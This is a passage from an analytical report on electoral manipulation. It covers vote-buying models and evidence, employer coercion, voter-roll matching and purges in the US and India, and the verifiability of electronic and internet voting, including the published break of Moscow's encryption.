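If the party never catches anyone, λ is zero, and it can buy votes only from people who don't care which party wins. But even a little monitoring makes a large difference. With β at 0.9, a 10 per cent chance of getting caught raises λ to 0.47, so a $20 gift is enough to win over anyone whose dislike of the party is worth up to about $9.50. Raising the chance to 50 per cent increases that limit only to about $16.40. The gift still won't win over strong opponents, and loyal supporters cannot credibly threaten to leave, so Stokes expects parties to pay people who are mildly opposed to them.

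She tested the model in Argentina, where parties printed their own ballot papers. Party workers could give a voter the ballot in a taxi and take them straight to the queue, leaving the voter little chance to swap it. Workers also lived among the voters they were trying to influence. In a 2003 survey of 2,000 Argentines, 37 per cent thought party workers could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted. An earlier survey found that people in smaller towns, where neighbours know more about each other, were more likely to report gifts.

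Nichter (2008), in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, offers the simpler explanation that a party can pay its own supporters to turn out, so it only needs to see whether they went to the polls. His theory predicts gifts to strong supporters rather than to the mild opponents Stokes's theory predicts. He finds that her Argentine data fit his theory better, although parties buy both votes and turnout.

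Parties can also pay opponents to stay at home. *Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) cites party workers who paid them to do so in rural New York a century ago, and others who bought opponents' identity cards in Guyana. A changed vote is worth twice as much to a party as one extra supporter or one absent opponent, but a party can easily check only whether someone voted. The paper's model therefore predicts that stronger ballot secrecy will push parties towards buying turnout and abstention instead of ending the payments.

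Some people who sell their votes keep the bargain even when nobody monitors them. *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity* (Finan and Schechter, 2012) combined a survey with an experiment that measured how strongly people return favours, and found that politicians target those who feel obliged to repay a gift. *Temptation in Vote-Selling* reports a field experiment in the Philippines that fits this finding. Inviting people to promise not to sell their votes cut vote selling by 10.9 percentage points in the race with the smallest payments. Inviting them to take the money but vote their conscience worked significantly less well.

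But that sense of obligation can weaken. Before Uganda's 2016 elections, civil society groups campaigned against vote buying in 1,427 villages. In *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely*, Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues found that politicians offered as many gifts as before, but well-funded incumbents, who buy the most votes, lost votes to poorer challengers. They attribute the shift to changed village norms and to the way candidates responded.

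It is also hard to show that gifts raise turnout. *The Machine Works* reports that existing studies find no effect on average, and attributes this to measurement problems. Many surveys ask about gifts but not what the party wanted in return, so the effects of payments to vote and payments to stay at home partly cancel out.

### What better predictions would change

One party worker told Stokes that she had about 40 voters to bring out and only ten bags of food to give them. Predictive software could help her choose who gets the bags. The table uses invented numbers for a neighbourhood with five groups of equal size and a $10 gift. It assumes that people paid to vote or to stay at home do so, because the party can check whether they voted. It also assumes that half of the wavering voters who would have chosen the opposition keep a promise to switch.

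| Type of voter | Chance of backing the government, if voting | Chance of voting | Best use of a gift | Votes added to the lead per gift | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, nearly always votes | 90% | 95% | Pay to vote | 0.04 | $250 |
| Loyal, often stays at home | 90% | 40% | Pay to vote | 0.48 | $21 |
| Wavering, usually votes | 50% | 90% | Pay to switch | 0.45 | $22 |
| Opposed, usually votes | 10% | 90% | Pay to stay at home | 0.72 | $14 |
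| Opposed, rarely votes | 10% | 20% | Pay to stay at home | 0.16 | $63 |

A party that knew only the neighbourhood averages would see an even split and not know whom to pay. If it paid people at random to vote, it would lose a net 0.04 votes per gift, because the opposition has more supporters who would otherwise stay at home. With individual predictions, it would pay the unreliable loyalists to vote, buy the votes of some wavering voters, and pay or pressure the regular opposition voters to stay away. It would ignore the first and last groups.

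The party could not use the predictions to learn who kept the bargain. Suppose it pays 1,000 of the wavering voters. About 450 would have voted for the opposition without the payment, and 225 of those take the money and do so anyway. All 1,000 had the same score before the election, so the score cannot identify the 225, and punishing people based on it would give nobody a reason to comply. Stokes distinguishes a voter's type (which party they lean towards) from their action (how they vote). Prediction improves the party's knowledge of the type, but p in her formula depends on evidence about the action.

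The party can learn slightly more from the results of a small polling station. If its vote there falls well short of the forecast, some people probably broke their promises. The party still won't know which ones, but it can punish the whole group.

### Asking people what they would rather hide

Many people won't admit to an interviewer that they sold their vote or gave in to a threat. Researchers get around this with a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one group a short list of harmless campaign activities, such as putting up posters. The other group sees the same list plus the sensitive item. Everyone says how many of the activities happened to them, but not which ones. The estimate is:

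Share affected = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

If the averages were 1.84 and 1.60, for example, the estimate would be 24 per cent. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra item doesn't change how they count the others. It is also less precise than a direct question. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their answers, the margin of error would be about 11 points. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would reduce it to less than 3 points, but many of them might lie.

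*Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (Gonzalez‐Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues, 2012) reports a nationally representative survey, conducted after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections, that used both a direct question and a list experiment. Only 2 per cent of registered voters said directly that a campaign had offered them a gift or service for their vote, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 24 per cent. The survey measured offers, so it doesn't show how many people accepted one or changed their vote.

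The 22-point gap in Nicaragua is unusually large. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias in direct answers is often below 10 points and sometimes negligible. The Nicaraguan result is therefore a poor basis for assuming that vote buying elsewhere is twelve times as common as people admit.

### Pressure from employers and mayors

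In March 2012, an electronics factory in the Russian city of Ryazan made the Sunday of the presidential election a working day and instructed its employees, on factory letterhead, to obtain absentee ballots and vote at work. Such pressure was common, though rarely so open. For *Political Machines at Work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary election and found that just under a quarter of employers had tried to mobilise their staff politically.

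Mobilisation can be as mild as a poster in the canteen. *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout in Russia* uses list experiments to measure coercion, and estimates that 17 per cent of employed voters experienced it in 2012 and 10 per cent in the 2014 regional elections. When interviewers asked directly about individual threats at work in 2014, fewer than 1 per cent said yes.

The same study tested which kinds of pressure work. Three weeks after the 2014 elections, interviewers asked 4,200 people in 20 regions to imagine that someone approached them before the next parliamentary election. The scenarios varied in who approached them and what that person did, and respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to vote.

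| What the person does | Employer | Party activist | Local official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks them to vote | 2.79 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| Offers a reward | 2.66 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| Threatens them personally | 2.77 | 2.54 | 2.51 |
| Threatens their whole workplace | 2.98 | 2.66 | 2.92 |

Employers got the best response with every method, and offering payment worked less well than just asking. The most effective approach was to threaten the whole workplace with layoffs or closure if turnout was low. To make such a threat, an employer needs to know only the group's turnout, which is easier to observe than each worker's behaviour. The differences are modest and the scenarios were hypothetical, but workers whose employers had mobilised them in 2014 were also 7 to 18 percentage points more likely to report voting. *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout* (Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, 2019)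 extended the study to Venezuela and found that appeals from bosses worked better than appeals from party organisers there too.

*Vote Mobilization at Work* finds that workplace pressure lowers political support among the wider public, most of whom disapprove of it. Free media make such pressure less common by making exposure more likely.

In poor villages, the pressure may come from whoever controls welfare. Mares and Young's *Conditionality & coercion* describes mayors and bureaucrats in Hungary and Romania who offered social benefits to people who would support their candidates and threatened others. A mayor who controls benefits can make such a threat without a data system. Mares and Young's Hungarian surveys used list experiments in 93 villages across three counties. According to ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary*, the surveys documented vote buying, benefits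 in exchange for votes, threats to cut benefits, and threats from employers and moneylenders.

### When voters doubt that the ballot is secret

Frightened voters care whether someone might find out how they voted, so a party can gain when people doubt that the ballot is secret, even if it is. Ascencio and Chang argue in *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?* that offering a gift creates this doubt. A voter may reason that a party wouldn't waste money on people whose votes it couldn't check.

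Researchers asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election in which they supported one of the two leading candidates. Half read that a party worker for the rival candidate offered them goods, and the other half that the worker did not. All then rated, from 0 to 3, how likely it was that the worker could find out how they had voted. The average was 1.22 with the offer and 1.04 without it. The share who thought it very likely was about 16 per cent with the offer and about 12 per cent without it.

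The effect is small, but a single sentence about an imaginary gift produced it. In a laboratory experiment, people who received a bribe were also more likely to doubt that their vote was secret and to vote for the candidate who paid. Ascencio and Chang found that this doubt accounted for a sizeable part of the change in votes.

A party that cannot monitor anyone might therefore benefit from the same bluff as a government that exaggerates its surveillance. Talk of AI could make the bluff more convincing, though neither experiment tested that. Voters might be harder to frighten if they learn that a prediction is only a guess, so opposition parties have a reason to explain this.

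### Cards, check-ins and supervised voting

Venezuela built a national data system that could support this kind of pressure. In 2017 the government introduced the Carnet de la Patria, or homeland card, which carries a QR code. The government used the card to distribute cash bonuses and subsidised food during a severe shortage. At the 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up checkpoints called "red points" near polling stations, where people could have their cards scanned. A scan could show that someone had come to the polls, but not how they had voted. It could still frighten people who depended on the food and weren't sure how much the government knew.

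The ruling party set up red points again in 2024. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2024) describes them as social pressure on voters. Its observers also heard numerous reports that officials used state-funded social programmes to encourage or pressure people to support President Maduro. Yet the Carter Center judged that the voting machines kept the ballot secret. Opposition representatives collected copies of the tally sheets, the signed records of each machine's vote count, from about 82 per cent of polling stations. These showed a clear opposition victory, so any votes gained through pressure were too few for Maduro to win the vote.

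Russian employers have used similar checks on attendance. In the 2024 presidential election, some reportedly made staff scan a QR code at the polling station to prove they had voted. Online voting can make this check unnecessary. Dmitry Gudkov, an exiled opposition politician, told the Kyiv Independent (*Russia's rigged election gives Putin a mandate for all-out war*, 2026) that large companies gathered employees at work to vote online in the parliamentary election of September 2026, so they didn't have to transport people or track them one by one. He thought managers had probably told employees which buttons to press.

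That is one opponent's account, but a manager can look at the screen while someone votes, and encryption can protect the vote only after it leaves the voter's device. In Stokes's terms, p rises to nearly one for anyone who votes under supervision.

Supervision may have been patchier than Gudkov's account suggests. The ruling party, United Russia, officially won 49.1 per cent of the online vote outside Moscow, compared with 58 per cent overall. Two Russian analysts had expected a much higher online figure, because the authorities mostly use online voting to make public employees take part. Some employees may have voted freely, or officials may have inflated the paper count more than the online one, but we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

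Cards, QR codes and online ballots are digital tools, but none of these practices is a documented use of AI. The accounts from Venezuela and Russia describe scans, lists and supervisors, but not software that predicts how people will vote.

### What merged records would allow

A government that combined welfare, payment and location records could go further, though this is still a projection. It could use welfare and payment records to identify who could least afford to lose a benefit, and when they were short of money. Predictive software could estimate each person's politics and likelihood of voting, as in the table. The government could then use phone location data to check who had gone to a polling station, and automatically release or withhold a bonus through a payment system.

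Such a system would be most useful for buying turnout and abstention, because the government would only need to check attendance. It could also replace many of the local party workers who now choose the recipients and may keep some of the gifts. But it would make mistakes, because people can leave their phones at home or walk past a polling station without voting. The government would still have no proof of how anyone voted unless people voted under supervision or had to photograph their ballots.

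A welfare office could pass off an automatic penalty as a technical fault. But the penalty would influence votes only if people knew the rule behind it, so the government could not keep the rule completely secret and would risk the public anger such pressure provokes.

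## Administrative records: voter rolls, matching software and election commissions

An official can remove a name from the voter roll without knowing how that person votes. Officials have good reasons to remove names, since people die, move and register twice. But someone has to decide which records to compare and what happens to a voter who doesn't answer a letter. Those decisions can stop eligible voters from voting, even if no one intends it.

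### How officials match records

Matching software takes two lists, such as the voter rolls of two American states, standardizes the names and compares the fields the lists share, usually first name, last name and date of birth. It may require exact agreement, or it may estimate the probability that two records belong to the same person and accept every pair above a threshold. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that used thresholds between 0.75 and 0.95. A lower threshold produces more false matches and a higher one misses more true matches, the same trade-off as in a search for dissidents.

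An official then decides what to do about the matches. Keeping a name until officials prove that it is a duplicate can leave extra names on the roll, while removing it unless the voter objects can strike off eligible voters who were away or cannot find their papers.

Even an exact match can be wrong, because many people share a name. If n voters have the same name and the same year of birth, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has about a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday:

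Expected false matches = n(n − 1) / (2 × 365)

A hundred such voters produce about 14 false matches, but a thousand produce about 1,370, roughly a hundred times as many. This is why merging the rolls of many states creates so many false matches. Uneven birthdays add more. Women called June, for example, were often born in June. Some officials also enter the first of the month when they don't know a birthday. Goel and colleagues found a first-of-the-month birthday on 14 per cent of the 2012 vote records, when about 3 per cent would be normal.

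They estimated how many people voted twice in that year's presidential election by subtracting the matches expected by chance from the matches they observed. Among 104 million vote records, 763,133 pairs shared a name and birth date, but only about 21,700 of these were double votes. For the whole country, that is about one for every 4,000 votes. This estimate is probably too high, because clerks sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. An error rate of 1.3 per cent would explain nearly all the apparent double votes, and an audit in Philadelphia found a rate of about 1 per cent.

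### The Crosscheck programme

The Interstate Crosscheck Program was a group of American states that compared their voter rolls to find duplicates. In 2012 it sent Iowa a list of 100,140 pairs of matching registrations. Goel and colleagues could check 34,900 of these pairs, because both states had recorded the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. In about a quarter of the pairs they checked, the digits differed, so the registrations belonged to different people. In the other 25,987, the same person was almost certainly registered in both states.

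Only seven of the 25,987 pairs had a vote recorded under both registrations. Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration when the digits and middle names agreed, on the assumption that the voter had moved. But in 2,542 pairs, the voter had used only the older registration, perhaps because they had moved away and later come back. Cancelling the older registrations would have impeded more than 300 lawful votes for every double vote it prevented.

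Indiana told its registrars to cancel older registrations based on name and birth date alone. In the Iowa data, such a rule would also have cancelled thousands of registrations that Social Security digits showed were not duplicates, and the ratio would have been about 800 to one. Some of these voters might have noticed in time and registered again.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem* argues for matching, and complains that too few states take part and that some ignore the reports they receive. It says one fraudulent vote is too many because it cancels a lawful one. But wrongly removing a voter also loses a lawful vote, so this argument supports investigating matches carefully much more than it supports cancelling registrations automatically.

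### India's revision of the rolls

India's Election Commission began a Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls in the state of Bihar in June 2025 and has since extended it to most of the country. By October 2026, officials had deleted more than 130 million names, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*. The Commission's reasons included migration, unreported deaths and illegal immigrants on the rolls.

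The revision put the burden of proof on many existing voters. Every voter in Bihar had to return a form within about a month, and anyone not on the 2003 roll also had to produce a document. Chief Justice Kant (2026) records the results in *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India*. The roll fell from 78.9 million names to 72.4 million in the draft. The Commission classed 2.2 million of the missing voters as dead, 3.6 million as moved or not found, and 0.7 million as registered more than once. It later added 2.15 million names and removed another 366,000, which left 74.2 million. The additions may include new voters, so they do not show how many people the Commission had wrongly excluded.

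West Bengal's revision relied more on software. Voters first had to link themselves or a relative to the 2002 roll. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative outlet, found that this check marked only 3 per cent of voters as suspicious. The Commission then switched on a second filter for what it called "logical discrepancies". Hindustan Times' *Top court flags 'logical discrepancy' in West Bengal voter roll revision* lists seven kinds, including a father's name that differed between the old and new records, a parent less than 15 or more than 50 years older than the voter, and more than six voters linked to one ancestor. The old roll was in Bengali and the new one in English, so a change from "Chowdhury" to "Choudhary" was enough to flag someone.

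By January 2026 the filter had flagged about 13.6 million people, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026). The court ordered officials to display their names in public and give them a hearing. By law, local registrars decide each case, but they could not always do so. The Reporters' Collective watched one registrar open the Commission's software and find that the button for approving voters had disappeared. More senior officials now had to approve the voters first.

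In February the Supreme Court of India cited a "trust deficit" between the Commission and the state government and gave the remaining cases to judicial officers. A party opposed to Prime Minister Narendra Modi ran the state government at the time. The numbers in the table come from Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea*.

| Stage in West Bengal | People or appeals |
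|---|---|
| Voters before the revision | 76.6 million |
| Dropped from the draft roll, December 2025 | 5.8 million |
| Flagged cases that judicial officers decided | About 6 million |
| Cleared | 3.28 million |
| Rejected | 2.71 million |
| Pending appeals by excluded voters | 2.2 million |
| Pending appeals by election officials against cleared voters | 1.6 million |

In all, officials removed about 9.1 million names. The Supreme Court Observer gives a figure of 8.4 million, or 10.9 per cent of the roll, probably because it subtracts names that were added.

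Few excluded voters got back on the roll before the state election in April. The court let anyone vote who won an appeal by 21 or 27 April, depending on the polling date, but 19 tribunals faced about 3.4 million appeals. A civil-rights campaigner calculated for The Quint's *Tribunals, Deadlines, Doubts* that the tribunals could hear 1,140 appeals a day at five minutes each. At that rate, the 2.2 million appeals from excluded voters would take nearly eight years of 250 working days each. By September, the tribunals had decided only about 100,000 appeals of all kinds.

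The official figures on who appealed also conflict. In August, Hindustan Times' *81% pleas before Bengal post-SIR tribunals seek cuts, not inclusion* (2026) reported that excluded voters had filed only about 700,000 of the appeals. The Commission's later figure of 2.2 million also appears in Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*. That article reports that on 23 November the court ordered more tribunals and priority for deleted voters, especially where municipal elections were coming up.

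In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the Bihar revision. Hindustan Times' *Election Commission acted within powers in SIR exercise, Supreme Court says* reports that a name on the roll creates a presumption that the voter is eligible, but the Commission may rebut it. The Commission may also examine citizenship for the purposes of the roll, although its finding does not remove anyone's citizenship. The judges relied partly on safeguards the court itself had imposed, such as publishing the names of excluded voters with reasons. They did not rule on the discrepancy filter, and in October the court confirmed that the filter's legality was still undecided.

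The filter applies fixed rules, so it is not AI. AI might have made fewer mistakes, because a model trained on Indian names could learn that two spellings often belong to one person. AI could also make abuse easier, because language models could fill in thousands of forms objecting to other people's registrations. Any voter or party can file such a form, and in October the court told the Commission to act against bulk filing of them. The court record does not show that anyone has used AI this way.

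### Who appoints the commissioners

Kant notes in the judgment that the framers of India's constitution wanted to keep the preparation of voter rolls out of the government's control. That independence depends heavily on who chooses the election commissioners. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose them together until Parliament passed a law. The law Parliament passed that December replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister selects.

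India's government has two of the three votes on the committee that selects election commissioners, so it can appoint one over the opposition's objection. This lets it control appointments lawfully, without fraud or pressure on individual officials. That does not prove that the commissioners favour the government, but it makes their neutrality harder to trust when they change the rules midway through a revision of the voter roll, as they did in West Bengal, and voters cannot get an appeal heard before the election.

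### American voter files and citizenship checks

In the United States, states keep the voter rolls. The Trump administration has tried to check them against federal citizenship records using SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system originally meant to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. RedState's *Here We Go Again* (2026), which supports the policy, explains that SAVE previously could not verify people born in the United States and generally handled one request at a time. The administration added searches by Social Security number and let states submit names in bulk.

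The Justice Department also asked nearly every state for its full voter file, including confidential data such as Social Security numbers. Eighteen states fully complied (CBS News, *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*), and the department sued 30 others (Sneed 2026, *Appeals court deals biggest setback yet to Trump DOJ’s demands*). It argued that noncitizens must not vote and that it needed the files to make sure states kept accurate rolls, as federal law requires. Prosecutors charged 13 noncitizens in one group of cases in October, but studies consistently find that noncitizen voting is rare.

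Critics object that SAVE may list naturalised citizens as foreigners because its data can be out of date. Registered noncitizens are also rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct matches. The Justice Department claimed that nearly 21,000 noncitizens were illegally registered in California. Data scientists working with an immigrants' rights group found that the department's list included dozens of citizens and thousands of people not currently registered in the state, according to sickofthis in *This Week in U.S. Human Rights*. After the November election, the US Supreme Court refused to make California set aside about 20,000 ballots from people on the list.

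The courts have treated the files and the database differently. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Michigan did not have to hand over its file. The department had relied on a 1960 civil rights law covering records that "come into" officials' possession, and the judges held that this did not include a file Michigan had created itself. By 10 November the department had lost in all 28 district courts with active cases, according to an opposing lawyer quoted in WHYY's *Judge rejects feds’ attempt to obtain Delaware’s private voting data*.

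In October, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the whole policy of collecting voter files and checking them for noncitizens, and her ruling covered the files the department already had. She found that the policy had removed American citizens from the rolls. She had also blocked the expanded SAVE in June, but the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in September to allow its use for now (CBS News, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*). States can still run their own rolls through SAVE while the case continues.

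Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) reported that SAVE had little effect on the 2026 midterms because federal law restricts mass removals close to an election. The Supreme Court may weaken that protection. According to Latina Lista's *The Supreme Court Case That Could Do What the SAVE Act Couldn't* (2026), the court hears a case on 8 December about whether Arizona can remove suspected noncitizens during the last 90 days before a vote. Voters removed that late would have the least time to correct a mistake.

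### Honest error or partisan design

Removal rates that differ between groups are a warning sign, but they do not prove intent. The Reporters' Collective cites an analysis of five polling booths in West Bengal. In one of them, Muslims made up 11 per cent of the voters whom officials marked as absent, moved or dead after home visits, but 72 per cent of those whom the discrepancy filter flagged. Names with many English spellings could produce such a gap by accident. To compare the risk for each group, one would need to know how many Muslims and non-Muslims were registered at that booth.

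Researchers would also need to know how many of the people removed were eligible. According to *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026), the Commission points out that judicial officers rejected 47 per cent of the flagged cases, which suggests that the filter found real problems. But 700 officers decided six million cases in six weeks, or about 200 each per day. At that speed, a rejection may mean only that someone lacked the right document. Kapil Sibal, a lawyer for the petitioners, claims the opposite in *The missing votes and the politics of electoral deletion* (2026), writing that tribunals restored the overwhelming majority of the names they considered, though those voters may have had unusually strong cases. Independent investigators could settle the matter by visiting a random sample of the people removed and comparing error rates by religion, district and party support.

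Evidence of intent would come from how officials chose and applied the rules. It would be suspicious if they adopted a filter after seeing whom it would flag, used it only where the opposition was strong, or kept it after learning that it made more mistakes with one group. West Bengal partly fits this description, because the Commission added the filter midway and had not used it in Bihar. But it later used the filter in Delhi too, and a weak first check might have been an honest reason to add a second.

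Election officials' own appeals are also hard to interpret. In 7,335 booths, they appealed against every voter whom the judicial officers had cleared. But these booths averaged fewer than four cleared voters each, and officials appealed against about half of all cleared voters in the state, so this would happen by chance in some booths. The appeal rate was highest in Kalimpong, a hill district with few Muslims, which religious targeting alone would not explain. A petition published by LiveLaw (2026) asks the Commission to release the number of applications and objections it received, accepted and rejected in each constituency.

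Roy reports that the Supreme Court would not interfere with a result unless the winning margin was smaller than the number of people excluded. Even with a margin that small, the removals might not have changed who won. Suppose a constituency excluded 10,000 eligible people, 70 per cent of whom would have voted, and those voters favoured the losing candidate by 60 to 40. Their votes would have cut the winner's lead by 1,400, not enough to overturn a margin of 5,000.

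## Technical examination: electronic and internet voting

A voter who stays on the roll still depends on whoever counts the ballot. Party observers can watch a paper ballot box and the count, but with electronic voting, a few people with access to the computer may be able to change thousands of votes without the observers noticing. An incumbent who controls such a system no longer needs the many local helpers that ordinary fraud requires. Computer scientists have therefore spent decades working on verifiability, the ability of voters and outsiders to check a result without trusting the officials or the software.

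### What people should be able to check

Verifiability has three parts, one for each stage at which a vote can go wrong.

| Property | Meaning | What a check would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The ballot that leaves the device contains the voter's choice | A virus that switches the candidate |
| Recorded as cast | The authorities store that ballot unchanged | A server that drops or replaces ballots |
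| Counted as recorded | The announced total is the correct sum of the stored ballots | An official who announces a different total |

Outsiders also need to know that every stored ballot came from a real voter, or officials could add votes for people who did not vote.

To keep the ballot secret, a voting system should also be receipt-free, giving voters no proof of how they voted. This is hard to combine with verifiability. The simplest way to reassure voters is to let them look up their own vote in the final count, but then an employer can make them look it up in front of him.

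In 2006 the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a further test, software independence. A voting system passes if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A machine that keeps only an electronic record fails, while one that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check can pass if someone later counts enough of the paper.

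### End-to-end verification

Online voting produces no paper that the voter can put in a box, so its designers use cryptography instead. A typical end-to-end verifiable election works like this:

1. The voter's device encrypts the choice and displays a short code that identifies the encrypted ballot.
2. The voter either casts the ballot or challenges the device. If challenged, the device reveals the random numbers it used, and a second device checks that the ballot contained the right choice. The voter then discards that ballot and makes a new one. A dishonest device has to encrypt the vote before it knows whether the voter will challenge it.
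3. The authorities publish all the encrypted ballots, and voters look for their codes.
4. Officials shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots to break the link with the voters, and publish a mathematical proof that they added, removed and changed nothing.
5. Several people with opposing interests, each holding part of the decryption key, combine their parts to decrypt the votes. They publish a proof that they did so correctly, which anyone can check with a computer.

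Tampering is likely to be noticed even if only a few voters check their ballots. If a virus alters 100 ballots and each voter has a 5 per cent chance of checking, the chance that nobody notices is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. But voters who find a problem may be unable to prove it to anyone else, and a hostile election commission can ignore them.

### Risk-limiting audits

Where there are paper ballots, a risk-limiting audit can check the announced winner by hand without counting every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. For example, if officials announce that a candidate won a two-way race by 55 to 45 but the other candidate actually won, an audit with a 5 per cent risk limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of confirming the announced winner.

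1. Officials secure the paper ballots and list how many are in each box.
2. They draw ballots at random, for instance by rolling dice in public to choose the numbers.
3. They start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for each ballot for the announced winner, and by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for each ballot for the loser.
4. If the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20, they stop and confirm the result.
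5. If the score is still below 20 after a large sample, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the announced result.

If the announced result is right, the audit needs about 600 ballots on average, whether the country has one million voters or a hundred million. A closer result of 51 to 49 needs about 15,000. If the announced winner actually lost or tied, the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. These figures hold only if nobody has tampered with the paper ballots, so whoever guards the boxes can defeat the audit by altering them.

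### Breaking Moscow's encryption

Moscow first used its own internet voting system on 8 September 2019, in three of the city parliament's 45 districts. In July the city had published some of the code and offered a reward of up to two million roubles to anyone who could break it. *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (Gaudry and Golovnev, 2019) describes two successful attacks.

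Moscow's system used ElGamal encryption, which works with remainders after division by a large prime number p. Officials choose a secret number s and publish two numbers, g and h = g^s. A voter's device picks a random number r and encrypts the vote m as the pair (g^r, h^r × m). Anyone who can work out s from g and h can read every vote, so p has to be large enough to make that impractical. Moscow's primes had fewer than 256 binary digits, a size that researchers had begun to break in the mid-1990s. The designers used three layers of encryption, but this only tripled an attacker's work. With free software and an ordinary desktop computer, Gaudry and Golovnev recovered the three secret keys in about 21 minutes, within the 12 hours allowed by the city's challenge.

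The city replaced the three layers with one and lengthened the prime to 1,024 digits. The new version still revealed whether the number standing for each vote was a square in remainder arithmetic, where some numbers are squares and others are not. The factor h^r that hid the vote was always a square, so multiplying by it did not change whether the vote's number was a square. Suppose p is 23, two candidates have the numbers 4 and 5, and the hiding factor is 2. The encrypted votes are 8 and 10. Eight is a square, because 10 × 10 = 100 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, but 10 is not, so anyone could tell the two votes apart without the key. If the two leading candidates in a district had one number of each kind, an observer could read most of the votes and follow the count during the day.

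The designers at first denied that this was a threat, then updated the public code two days before the election. The final encryption was hard to break in a day. Gaudry and Golovnev were more worried that the city had never published a specification and was making major changes at the last minute.

Moscow stored the encrypted ballots on a blockchain, a record in which each block of data contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who holds a copy can detect later changes. The city published the decryption key on election night but cut off public access to the blockchain a few hours later, apparently because of press reports about privacy and coercion. Journalists at Meduza, an independent Russian news site, had already saved the data and used the key to decrypt 9,810 ballots. In one of the three districts, fewer than 100 votes separated the top two candidates. Ella Pamfilova,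 who heads Russia's Central Election Commission, said afterwards that online voting should not expand nationwide in the coming years.

### From three districts to 33 regions

In Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, Communist candidates were ahead in Moscow until officials added the online votes overnight, which reversed their leads, as Világgazdaság's *A Kreml várakozásait is felülmúlta Putyin pártja* reports. The reversal does not prove fraud, because online voters may have been more loyal to the government, especially if their employers had told them to vote. But the losing candidates could not check by recounting the online votes, because there were no paper ballots for them.

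*A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) calls Moscow's online results completely fraudulent. It found no reason to suspect tampering in the online precincts it examined in the surrounding Moscow region, which uses a separate federal system. This is weak reassurance because the federal system publishes only the totals and the times it issued and received each ballot.

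By September 2026, Moscow and 32 other regions offered online voting to 48.4 million of Russia's 111 million voters. More than seven million used it, according to Radio 1's *Общественный контроль за ДЭГ будут развивать вместе с цифровыми технологиями* (2026). In Moscow, 3.12 million people had voted by the end of the second of three days, barely 400,000 of them on paper, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian Elections* (2026). Preliminary figures in Mossovetinfo's *Итоги голосования по ДЭГ в Госдуму подведены в Москве* (2026) give the ruling party, United Russia, 52.66 per cent of the city's electronic vote and show its candidates leading that vote in all 16 districts.

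Radio 1 describes a group of 12 officially approved observers in the Moscow region, drawn from political parties and the Civic Chamber, an official advisory body. They followed the numbers of ballots issued and received, and could save copies of the data in a "digital safe package" to compare with the final figures. A copy could expose changes made after it was saved, but not any ballots that officials had already added for people who never voted. Independent media reported that many people who had not voted online received messages saying that they had.

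Outsiders could check less than in 2019. Analysts could neither view nor download Moscow's blockchain data, the Kyiv Independent reports. Russia had also abolished the advisory members of election commissions, through whom parties and candidates used to monitor polling stations, according to Meduza's *Russia’s elections weren’t always this dishonest* (2026). It had not offered public video from polling stations since 2021, the same article says. Russia did not invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, making this the third election held without them, according to Fakti.bg's *Elections by the laws of the jungle* (2026). Even full access to the data would not have revealed supervised voting at work. Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) lists dozens of such cases.

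The Moscow government defends its electronic voting system on technical grounds. It says that nobody can change votes on the blockchain, that an "anonymiser" permanently separates each vote from the voter, and that nobody can read the votes before officials apply the key at the end, according to Moskva News Agency's *Московскую систему электронного голосования подготовили к выборам в Госдуму* (2026). The government also held a public test in August. But a blockchain protects votes from tampering by its owners only if other people hold copies. The anonymiser protects secrecy if it works as described, but it also makes it harder to trace a false ballot to the person in whose name it was cast.

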